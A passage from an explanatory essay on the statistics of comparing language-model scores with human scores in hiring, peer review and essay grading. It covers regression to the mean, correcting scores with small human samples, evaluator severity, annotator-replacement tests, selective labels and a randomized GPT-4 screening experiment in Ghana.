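| 5.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 7.5 | 6.73 | −0.77 |

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An evaluator that correctly shrinks its estimates toward the mean would appear to inflate scores even more. If its evidence were as reliable as the human average, it would give the papers in the lowest group 3.80 on average and appear to inflate their scores by 1.30.

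Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, derived the size of this effect for medical instruments. If the two sets of measurements have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, the difference between them has a correlation of

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

with the standard measurement, even when the new instrument treats low and high values alike. With $\rho = 0.83$, this comes to −0.29. With $\rho = 0.5$, it is −0.5, so the false trend is stronger where evaluators agree less.

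The choice of horizontal axis changes the trend in their blood pressure data. They subtracted arm readings from finger readings. The difference fell as pressure rose when plotted against the arm reading (r = −0.14), but it rose steeply against the finger reading (r = 0.44) and slightly against the average of the two (r = 0.17).

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) may show the reverse. It compared a model's scores with human scores for how biased chatbot answers were. It sorted the answers by the model's score and found the human scores "more compressed". Random error in the model's scores would produce this result even if people and the model used the scale in the same way.

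Regression to the mean affects Zhu and colleagues' finding that GPT-5-mini overrated weak conference papers most, because they grouped the papers by the same human averages that they compared with the model's scores. The gap between model and human scores fell by about 0.7 points for each additional point in the human average. If the model had inflated all papers equally, the gap would still fall by 1 minus the reliability of the human averages. With the reliability in the invented example, regression to the mean would therefore explain 0.31 of the 0.7. It would explain all of the 0.7 only if the reliability were as low as 0.3, which, with about four reviewers per paper, implies a correlation of about 0.1 between two reviewers of the same paper. Reviewers disagree a lot, but probably not that much, so the model probably did overrate weak papers more than strong ones, although by less than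 the published figures suggest.

Plotting differences against averages reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In the invented example, the false trend disappears if the model's scores contain as much random error as the human averages. If the model scored true quality exactly, the difference would still fall by 0.2 points for each one-point rise in the average, because only the human scores would contain random error. Bland and Altman acknowledge this limitation. *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses* (Hopkins, 2004) argues that such plots can mislead and recommends regression instead.

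Noise in the human averages lowers the regression slope, so an unbiased model can appear to compress its scores. In the invented example, such a model would have a slope of 0.69 instead of 1. Dividing the slope by the reliability of the human averages gives the correct value, but the employer can estimate that reliability only if several people have scored the same cases independently.

### Sorting cases without the scores being compared

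Setting the quality of the cases in advance avoids the problem, because chance errors in reviewers' scores then can't affect which group a case falls into. Rilke and Sliwka preset the quality levels of their applications, so regression to the mean in human scores can't explain why GPT-5-mini overrated the weakest ones most. Shrinkage of the model's own scores toward the average could still explain at least part of this.

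An employer can also add a few cases whose answers it already knows. For example, an applicant for a driving job who states that they have no licence must fail the licence criterion. Such cases reveal clear errors, but they are usually easier than the cases evaluators disagree on.

Researchers can sort ordinary cases by one human score and compare the model's scores with a second human score. Suppose two reviewers score each paper independently, each with the same amount of error as the human average in the table. Among papers that the first reviewer scored 2.5, an unbiased model and the second reviewer would both average 3.27. Both averages move back towards the mean by the same amount, so comparing them shows no false gap.

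Sharma and colleagues used this design. They picked one human review of each paper at random, sorted the papers by its score, and left that review out of the comparison. For papers that this reviewer had scored 3 or lower, the scores in AI-assisted reviews were still 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than those in the remaining human reviews. The gap was close to zero for medium and strong papers.

They also had GPT-4o review papers on its own. Its average scores stayed almost entirely between 6 and 7, whatever the held-out reviewer thought of the paper. GPT-4o is an old model, which the researchers chose partly because newer ones might have been trained on the real reviews. But the result is better evidence of compression than a comparison that uses the same human scores for both sorting and measuring.

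This design is limited because a single review sorts papers poorly. The "weak" group therefore contains some decent papers, which makes the difference between the weak and strong groups look smaller than it is. ICLR reviewers can also see one another's reviews and change their scores before the final ratings appear. If they influence one another, the held-out review shares some errors with the others, and part of the false gap returns.

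Regression to the mean can also reappear when researchers select cases. GPT-4o scored ICLR papers written without AI help 1.62 points higher than people did, but only 0.71 points higher in a sample of accepted papers. The conference accepts papers largely because of their human scores, so accepted papers are more likely to have had generous reviewers. That would narrow the gap even if the model were just as generous to good papers as to others.

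Another useful check is to test a person the same way as the model, by comparing that person's ratings with those of the remaining evaluators. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) did this with ratings of communication skills. GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at 0.76 with the human consensus, which placed the model third among six sources of ratings. Without the human comparison, nobody could say whether 0.76 was high or low for this task. The comparison may slightly favour the model, because the researchers had first picked it as the best of several. Each person may also be compared with a noisier average than the model is, because leaving out that person's own ratings leaves fewer to average.

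### Correcting many scores with a few human ones

An employer with thousands of applications doesn't need people to score all of them to find out how inflated the model's scores are. Suppose the model scores 2,000 applications and gives them an average of 3.6. Recruiters then score a random sample of them, and the model's scores for the sample are on average 0.5 points higher than theirs. The corrected average for all 2,000 is 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this method prediction-powered inference and gives the estimate as

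$$\text{corrected average} = \text{model average, all cases} - \text{average of (model − human), sample}.$$

The result estimates the average score the recruiters would have given if they had scored everything. It remains correct on average even if the model is badly biased, but a poor model makes it less precise.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews this requires. Let $n^*$ be the number of reviews that would give the desired precision without a model, $N$ the number of cases that the model scores, and $R^2$ the share of the variation in human scores that the model's scores can predict. Solving Kim's formula for the number of human reviews gives

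$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1 - R^2}}.$$

If 200 human reviews would be enough without a model, the formula gives these numbers:

| $R^2$ | Model scores 400 cases | Model scores 2,000 cases | No limit on model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |

With a good model, 65 human reviews can replace 200. Adding more model scores soon stops helping, because the number of human reviews can't fall below $n^*(1 - R^2)$. A model that predicts human scores poorly saves almost no human reviews. In the Swedish grant study, for example, the best correlation between a model's scores and the experts' was 0.33, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.1.

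To get these savings, the employer must choose the sample at random, or at least know each application's chance of selection. If recruiters check only the applications that the model rejected, the average difference in that group won't apply to the rest. The employer also needs an estimate of $R^2$ from a pilot study, and Kim warns that too high an estimate leads to too few human reviews. Like calibration, Kim's method treats the human scores as correct.

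If the model agrees with people better on some kinds of cases than on others, the employer can assign more human reviews to the kinds where they agree less. In Kim's example, a model scores two groups of 500 cases, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The employer needs to review 33 cases from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 reviews to reach the same precision, only about seven more.

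A similar correction works for yes-or-no decisions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{true share} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $p$ is the share of cases that the model passes, $q_1$ the share of truly good cases that it passes and $q_0$ the share of truly bad cases that it rejects. Suppose a model shortlists 60% of applicants. In a sample that recruiters have checked, it shortlists 90% of the applicants they would shortlist and rejects 70% of those they would reject. The recruiters would then shortlist $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 - 1) = 50\%$ of all applicants. If the model does little better than chance, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate becomes very unstable.

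Errors in the human sample carry over into this correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for them when the human error rates are known, provided the person and the model make mistakes independently. That condition probably fails if a polished but empty application misleads both.

Both corrections let the employer estimate figures for the whole applicant pool, such as its average quality or the share of applicants that recruiters would shortlist, but they don't show which applicants the model misjudged.

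### How many cases a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $\delta$ in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, an employer needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times s^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times s^2}{\delta^2}$$

applications with both scores. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, it takes 32 applications to detect inflation of half a point, 126 to detect a quarter of a point and 784 to detect a tenth. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

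The employer needs more applications to test whether scores are inflated more for weak applicants than for strong ones. To detect a half-point difference in average inflation between two groups of equal size, it needs about 63 applications in each group, or 126 in total. That is four times as many as it needs to detect average inflation of half a point.

Kucia and colleagues used existing data to find the smallest sample at which a 95% interval for the average difference between model and human scores excluded zero. Very small samples were often enough for grammar and conventions, which the models often marked much more harshly than people did, but content and organisation typically required much larger ones. An employer should treat these sample sizes as minimums, because a new sample of exactly that size would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

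Scores may be inflated even if the test result is not significant. If the employer tests only 30 applications and finds an average difference of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.67, so the data are consistent with both no inflation and inflation of two thirds of a point.

To show that inflation is negligible, the employer must decide how much inflation would matter and then check that the whole interval for the estimate lies within that margin. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses this approach to compare a classifier-like model called Jev with language models. It counts two evaluators as equally accurate only if the 90% interval for the difference in their accuracy lies within 5 percentage points of zero. Of 27 comparisons, 8 showed a significant difference, 8 met the condition for equality and 11 were inconclusive. Significance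 tests alone would not have distinguished the 11 inconclusive comparisons from the 8 that met the condition.

The researchers chose the 5-point margin after the fact, which weakens the result because a wider margin makes equality easier to show. An employer should set its margin before looking at the scores. If the margin is a quarter of a point and the standard deviation is 1.0, the employer needs about 140 applications for an 80% chance of showing that a model with no inflation is within the margin.

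With enough cases, however, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B scored the essays in Kucia and colleagues' largest collection only 0.05 points lower than people did, on a scale from 1 to 6. With 24,728 essays, this difference was significant at the 0.1% level, although it would hardly matter to anyone using the scores.

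## Differences among evaluators and between repeated runs

Comparing one model with one group of recruiters doesn't show what a different model would have done, or the same model on another run. The graduate's paragraph might get a 3 from one model, a 4 from another, and a 2 the next time the first model reads it. To see how much this matters, we can split a score into five parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{case quality} + \text{evaluator severity} + \text{disagreement} + \text{noise}.$$

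These invented numbers show how the model's 3 might come about. The average over all applications and evaluators is 3.0, and evaluators as a group would place the graduate 0.8 below it. This model is lenient and adds 0.5 to every application (for a severe evaluator, the number would be negative). It also rates this application 0.4 higher than its general leniency explains, perhaps because the wording resembles its own. This run happened to come out 0.1 low. The sum is 3.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 3.0.

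"Case quality" here means whatever evaluators have in common. If they all overrate polished prose, the equation counts polish as quality.

Sunkavalli measured these parts by having 12 models score the same 977 Portuguese school essays three times each:

| Source of variation in the scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Severity of the model | 16.7% |
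| Disagreement between models about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Noise between runs of the same model | 7.8% |

Noise is the easiest part to notice, because anyone can run a model twice, but it was the smallest of the four.

### When severity matters

A single evaluator's severity leaves its ranking of the applicants intact, so an employer who invites the ten best can ignore it.

Evaluators' severity matters when several of them divide the files among themselves. Suppose two equally good applicants both deserve a 3.2. If one file goes to an evaluator who scores half a point high and the other to an evaluator who scores half a point low, the applicants get 3.7 and 2.7, and one ranks far above the other only because of who scored them. Severity also matters with a single evaluator if there is a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 3, the lenient evaluator would pass both applicants and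 the severe one would reject both.

Models can differ greatly in severity. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters. The raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. This exaggerates the difference, because the harshest and most lenient of 11 evaluators will usually be further apart than two evaluators. Measured by standard deviation, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'. Recruiters without common training may well differ more than these raters did.

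An employer can also split files between two models by accident if it updates its model halfway through a hiring round. All five version changes in the study changed how severely the model scored. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the Portuguese scores by 133 points on average, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The old version may not stay available, as the provider withdrew one of the 12 models during the study. Scoring the same essays with both versions is a simple way to check for a shift. With 20 essays, this had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

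### Ten runs of one model or one run of three

When every evaluator scores every applicant and only the ranking counts, severity drops out. The reliability of the average score is then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_d^2}{m} + \dfrac{\sigma_n^2}{m \times r}},$$

where $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the variances of case quality, disagreement and noise, $m$ is the number of evaluators and $r$ the number of runs of each. Extra runs reduce only the noise, while extra evaluators reduce both noise and disagreement.

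Suppose the variances are 1 for quality, 0.8 for disagreement and 0.4 for noise. These numbers are invented.

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One run of one model | 0.45 |
| Ten runs of one model | 0.54 |
| One run each of three models, independent disagreements | 0.71 |
| One run each of three models, disagreements correlated at 0.5 | 0.60 |
| One run each of three models, disagreements correlated at 0.9 | 0.53 |

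Even an unlimited number of runs would bring the single model only to 0.56. If it overrates the graduate because of her wording, it will do so on nearly every run, and the average will contain the same error. Using three models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. When their disagreements have a correlation of 0.9, running all three once is slightly worse than running one of them ten times. With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of models would do no better than three independent ones.

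Correlated errors can also make a score look more reliable than it is. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the disagreement variance is common to all three models, and an employer with no other evaluators can't distinguish this shared error from applicants' quality. Reliability calculated from the models' agreement would then be 0.84, although the true figure is 0.60. To discover the problem, the employer needs a reference standard that doesn't come from models, and has to check whether the models differ from it in the same direction on the same cases. Nobody has shown that models' errors about applicants are as strongly correlated as their errors in Zou and Liu's statistical estimates, but an employer shouldn't assume the errors are independent.

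With Sunkavalli's variances, the formula gives 0.72 for one run of one model, 0.79 for ten runs of the same model and 0.89 for one run each of three models. These figures measure how consistently such models would rank the essays, and they are much higher than the models' correlations with the human scores, which were about 0.5. Part of that gap is due to unreliable human scores. But on the English essays, where a second trained rater was available, a model's average over three runs was closer to the human scores than the two raters were to each other in only one of the four sets.

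A cheaper way to reduce noise is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The study's temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the noise, depending on the model. Harsh models would still be harsh at a temperature of zero, because lowering it that far changed no model's severity by more than 9 points out of 1000.

### Estimating each evaluator's severity

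Many studies report reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC). One common version, written ICC(2,1), counts severity as an error:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \sigma_n^2}.$$

In the invented example, a severity variance $\sigma_s^2$ of 0.3 gives 0.40 for one run, compared with 0.45 when severity doesn't matter. In the Portuguese data, the corresponding figures are 0.60 and 0.72. The lower figure applies when an employer splits files among randomly chosen evaluators.

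An ICC doesn't show which evaluators are severe. For that, exam boards and researchers use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to scores for summaries:

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a summary scores $c+1$ rather than $c$. These odds rise with the quality of the summary, $\theta$, and fall with the severity of the rater, $\rho$. They also depend on $\delta$, how hard it is to score well on the dimension being rated (such as fluency), and on $\tau_c$, how hard the step from $c$ to $c+1$ is. One extra unit of severity divides the odds by about 2.7. If an application has an even chance of getting a 4 rather than a 3 from one recruiter, the chance falls to 27% with a recruiter who is one unit more severe. Sunkavalli's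 harshest and most lenient models were 2.72 units apart, which changes the odds by a factor of about 15.

After estimating severity, researchers can calculate the score that a case would have received from an evaluator of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses these "fair average" scores, from 12 human raters, as its reference standard for language learners' writing. An employer could make the same correction when recruiters divide the files among themselves, but would need to distinguish severe recruiters from those who had weak piles. If everyone also scores a few common files, the employer can make this distinction. Assigning files at random also helps, because large piles will then be about equally strong.

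The standard statistical model assumes that an evaluator is equally severe towards every case, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls possibly unrealistic. Sunkavalli tested this assumption on the English essays, using the second rater to avoid the false trend that regression to the mean would create. In two of the four sets, all 11 language models were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones. Another set showed no such pattern, and in the last one the typical language model was more generous to strong essays. A single severity correction would therefore have been wrong for many essays in at least two of the sets. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured, rather than adjusting the statistical model until it fits.

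Few studies have estimated the severity of people and language models on one scale, and their results differ. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the language model was the most lenient scorer in both tasks, an older type of machine learning model was the strictest, and the people were in between. In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, 11 of the 12 models scored more severely than people did. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted its statistical model separately for people and for language models, so its severity estimates for the two groups can't be compared directly. An employer can't infer from these results whether its own language model will be lenient or severe.

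### Three models on the same conference papers

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three leading models on 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and accepted 100 as talks, which it offers to very few authors. The researchers matched the three groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision. Each model reviewed each paper once, with the same instructions and a scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The table shows median scores.

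| Evaluator | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, average per paper | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but unlike the human scores, none of the models' scores significantly distinguished the talks from the posters. Gemini was clearly more lenient than the other two and gave 16 rejected papers an 8. A 6 from Gemini was typical of a rejected paper, while a 6 from GPT-5.4 or Claude was typical of an accepted one. If the conference had divided the papers among the three models and ranked them all together, the papers Gemini scored would have had a large advantage.

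Leniency doesn't explain all the differences. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored rejected papers and posters about as people did, but scored talks lower than people did. None of the models used 0 or 10, although people used both. The models also criticised missing comparisons with existing methods more often than people did, and computing costs less often. These differences would make a model and a person disagree about particular papers even if both were equally severe.

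The comparison favours the human reviewers in two ways. The conference based its decisions partly on their scores, so those scores should match the decisions well regardless of the papers' quality. Averaging several reviewers' scores also reduces noise and allows values such as 5.33, while each model gave one score in steps of two. A model that would have rated the talks slightly higher on a finer scale could easily have given both groups a 6.

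The study may also be smaller than it appears. The published test statistics and p-values for accepted against rejected papers fit groups of 100 and 50, but not groups of 200 and 100. If the groups were 100 and 50, an accepted paper outscored a rejected one in 92% of possible pairs for the human reviewers, 79% for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude and 69% for Gemini, counting ties as half. The models' scores would then have separated accepted from rejected papers, but much less well than the human reviewers' scores did. With smaller groups, the failure to separate talks from posters is also weaker evidence that the models rated them alike.

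### Short answers from future school principals

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses* (Rubin and Grissom, 2026) studied texts much closer in length to the graduate's application. Aspiring school principals in Tennessee wrote about 50 words on which of two teachers they would hire, and answered an interview question on recruitment in about 250 words. Trained people and six models scored the answers with the same detailed criteria. The researchers ran each model ten times and compared its average with the average human score. The table shows the ICCs for the written answers when the prompt included worked examples with reasons.

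| Evaluators compared | Strength of reasoning | Which teacher they preferred | Hiring priorities mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scorers with one another | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with human average | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 with human average | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Amazon Nova Lite with human average | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The models did best where the answer stated what the scorer had to find, such as which teacher the writer would hire. They did worse at rating how convincing the reasoning was, where no model matched the human figure with any prompt. Every model also rated the reasoning higher than people did on average, by 0.24 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale. Judging an applicant from a short text is usually more like rating reasoning than finding a stated preference.

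The human figures in the table may make the models look better than they are. The models' figures compare an average of ten runs with an average of several people's scores, and averaging reduces the error in both, whereas the human ICC measures how well single scorers agree. A fairer comparison would test each person against the average of the others. The models fell short of the human figures for reasoning despite this advantage, so those results are more informative than the ones where the models scored higher.

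Rubin and Grissom ran each model 50 times on a separate set of answers and found that the average changed little after about ten runs, so they chose ten.

People may need to score only a small share of the answers to estimate the ICC. For the written answers, samples of 8% to 30% gave estimates within 5% of the ICC calculated from all the answers, but each estimate was an average over 50 random samples. An employer would draw only one sample, so its estimate could be much further off.

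### An audit of interview scoring

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested nine models on behavioural interviews, in which applicants describe how they handled past work situations. The models rated ten answers from a popular online collection on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", repeating each rating 10 to 50 times. They chose "Leaning Hire" in 77% of the 4,600 ratings and never chose "No Hire".

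The audit treats this as a failure to use the scale, but the ten answers, one per question, all came from a collection of recommended answers, so they may have been similar in quality. Without human ratings, nobody can tell whether a good interviewer would have given them a wider range of scores.

Consistency between runs varied widely, with ICCs from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. The paper's text reports one model above 0.75 and four below 0.50, but its table shows three above 0.75 and two below 0.50. A low ICC doesn't always mean that a model's ratings change much between runs. GPT-5.4-mini usually repeated its rating, but its ICC was only 0.34 because the ICC measures consistency relative to the variation between answers, and the model gave nearly all the answers the same rating. Running this model more often would not help an employer, because it barely distinguishes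 between applicants.

In the audit, models from the same company also sometimes disagreed more than models from different ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro had a rank correlation of 0.31, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of 0.87. But two Gemini models had the highest correlation in the published selection, 0.94, so the pattern isn't general. With only ten answers, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The results are a good reason to test a new version before switching to it, but they can't show which models an employer should combine.

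The data do not establish the claim that the type of question can change the rating of an identical answer by two grades. Each question had its own answer, so the difference in ratings may have come from the answers. To test the claim, the researchers would have to present the same answer under several questions.

### Could the model take a recruiter's place?

Since recruiters also disagree with one another, an employer may want to know whether a model agrees with them as closely as another recruiter would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. It requires scores from at least three people on the same set of cases, typically 50 to 100 cases.

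The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose three recruiters give an application 2, 3 and 4, and the model gives it a 4. When the test leaves out the recruiter who gave the 2, it compares that 2 and the model's 4 with the remaining scores of 3 and 4. The model is closer, so it wins this case. Over all cases, the test calculates how often the model is at least as close to the remaining recruiters as the left-out one, $p_{\text{model}}$, and how often the reverse is true, $p_{\text{person}}$. The model beats that recruiter if the data show, with statistical significance, that

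$$p_{\text{model}} > p_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon.$$

The model passes if it beats at least half of the recruiters. Calderon and colleagues set the margin $\varepsilon$, which allows for the lower cost of a model, at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled people and 0.1 for online workers. A model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts it would replace. In nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some prompt.

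A model gets a perfect result in this test by matching the panel's average score, or its majority answer when the answers are categories. It would therefore lose points for correcting a mistake that all the recruiters made, and gain points for sharing a prejudice with them, such as the Swedish fellowship panels' harsher treatment of women.

The test is also hard to interpret when the panel is unreliable. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, because chance then largely determines who is closer to the rest. But a useless model can also pass. If the recruiters scored at random, a model that did the same would be closer to the others about as often as the left-out recruiter would. The difference between $p_{\text{model}}$ and $p_{\text{person}}$ would be near zero, which is within the margin, so with enough cases the model would pass.

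*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for organisations where different people score different cases, as recruiters usually do. Each case still needs at least three human scores. The test repeatedly draws three of them, replaces one with the model's and checks how much agreement falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two evaluators. By default, the test allows disagreement to grow by up to 10%.

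Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Results varied greatly by task. All 11 models passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Agreement among people on the loneliness dataset was 0.90, and replacing one person with a model lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61.

One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed were also accurate. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But people agreed strongly about these photographs. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. Omar and colleagues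 therefore recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. An employer whose recruiters fall below that level should first find out why they disagree, perhaps by giving them clearer criteria or longer files, because matching such a panel would be almost no evidence of how good a model's judgement is.

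## Comparing both with what happened later

When a recruiter and a model disagree about applicants, an employer could find out which is more accurate by hiring many of the applicants, recording how they do, and checking whose scores better predicted the results. Asking more recruiters or more models would show only which view is more common. The image-typing task allowed a comparison with outcomes, but employers can rarely make one, because they see job performance only for the people they hired.

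### When only the hired have outcomes

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses it with two probabilities. An employer wants to know

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X),$$

the chance that an applicant with file $X$ would do well. Records of past hires give

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X, D = 1),$$

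the chance for an applicant with that file whom a person also chose to hire ($D = 1$). Medicine has a much older version of the problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, such as those they already suspect of having a disease, the records can give a wrong picture of how accurate a cheaper test is.

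An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Of 200 applicants, 100 would do well in the job. A recruiter and a model are equally accurate, each choosing 70 of the 100 good applicants and 30 of the 100 poor ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who chooses the applicant | Applicants | Would do well |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 49 |
| Only the recruiter | 42 | 21 |
| Only the model | 42 | 21 |
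| Neither | 58 | 9 |

The employer hires the recruiter's 100 choices, and 70 of them do well. When it checks the model against the same records, it has outcomes for only the 58 people the model also chose. Of those, 49 did well, which is 84%. The model looks far better than the recruiter, but only because all 58 were chosen by two good judges, the recruiter and the model, instead of one.

If the employer instead counts everyone it didn't hire as a failure, the model has 49 successes among 100 choices and looks much worse than the recruiter. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies this assumption as one way an algorithm trained on past decisions can inherit the bias of the people who made them.

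Adjusting for what is in the files may not solve the problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person who made the decision may have known things that the records leave out. If a recruiter hired a few people with weak CVs because they impressed her on the phone, their later success would make it look as if a weak CV doesn't matter.

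Random selection solves this problem. If the employer also hires a random 50 of the 100 applicants the recruiter rejected, about 21 of them will be people the model chose, and about half of those will do well. Counting each of those 21 twice, because the employer hired only half of the rejected applicants, brings the model's success rate back to 70%. This is expensive, since about 35 of the 50 extra hires will do badly. Interviewing applicants at random costs less than hiring them at random. An employer can also let chance decide which evaluator's score counts for each applicant, or find out how rejected applicants did elsewhere.

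### GPT-4 and teaching applicants in Ghana

In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) randomly chose whose score counted. They worked with a non-profit organisation in Ghana that places recent graduates in disadvantaged rural schools for two years. In 2023, 697 eligible applicants answered six essay questions, on topics such as what an excellent education is and how they had overcome a challenge. Evaluators graded each answer from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and applicants who scored at least 18 points in total were invited to an assessment day.

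GPT-4 graded every application using the same criteria plus some extra guidance. People also graded every application, some of them with GPT-4's help. For each applicant, a random draw determined whether the grade that counted came from a person alone (194 applicants), from GPT-4 alone (175) or from a person who had seen GPT-4's suggestion (328).

The assessment day consisted of a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. Different evaluators ran it, without knowing who had graded the essays or how. Applicants who averaged at least 50 out of 100 received an offer. Hiring success meant that an applicant received and accepted an offer.

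| Per 100 applicants | Person alone | GPT-4 alone | Person with GPT-4's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 59 | 93 | 66 |
| Attended | 28 | 48 | 33 |
| Received an offer | 21 | 39 | 25 |
| Hired | 15 | 26 | 17 |

Letting GPT-4 decide raised the hiring rate by 10.9 percentage points, or 73%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 19 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain. When people could override the model, the gain was 1.9 points and not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 8 points, so a modest benefit is still possible.

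Most of GPT-4's gain came from inviting more people. It graded the same answers higher than people did, with an average of 3.7 compared with 3.0. The cut-off was fixed at 18, an average of 3 per answer, so GPT-4 let far more applicants through. Among applicants who attended the assessment day, those GPT-4 had selected were not significantly more likely to get an offer. GPT-4's grades were inflated relative to the human grades, which helped here because the organisation had places to fill and human graders were rejecting applicants who could have filled them.

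The result reflects the quality of the human screening at least as much as that of GPT-4's. GPT-4 invited nearly everyone, which should have lowered the success rate per invitation if people had been picking out the better applicants. Instead, GPT-4's choices led to about 28 hires per 100 invitations, compared with about 25 for people's choices. Two people grading the same answer gave it the same grade only 44% of the time, so a good deal of the human screening was chance. The organisation might have achieved much of the gain by keeping its human graders and lowering the cut-off, but the experiment didn't test this.

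There is also some evidence that GPT-4 ranked applicants better than people did. Awuah and colleagues compared the applicants ranked highest by people with those ranked highest by GPT-4, which removes the effect of leniency. Of the top 30 ranked by people, 31% received an offer, and the rate was 25 percentage points higher for GPT-4's top 30. For the top 10, the difference was 38 percentage points. These samples are small, though, and tied grades made the groups larger than 30 and 10.

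Another comparison gives only weak evidence that GPT-4's grades predicted assessment-day results better than people's grades did. Among applicants who attended, GPT-4's grades correlated at 0.35 with the results in the GPT-4 group, while people's grades correlated at 0.07 in the human group. But the human group included only applicants to whom a person had given at least 18 points, whereas GPT-4 had excluded almost nobody from its group. Excluding low grades usually weakens a correlation. When the researchers entered both grades for all 247 attendees into one regression, GPT-4's grade was the stronger predictor, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.36).

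### Why people overrode the model

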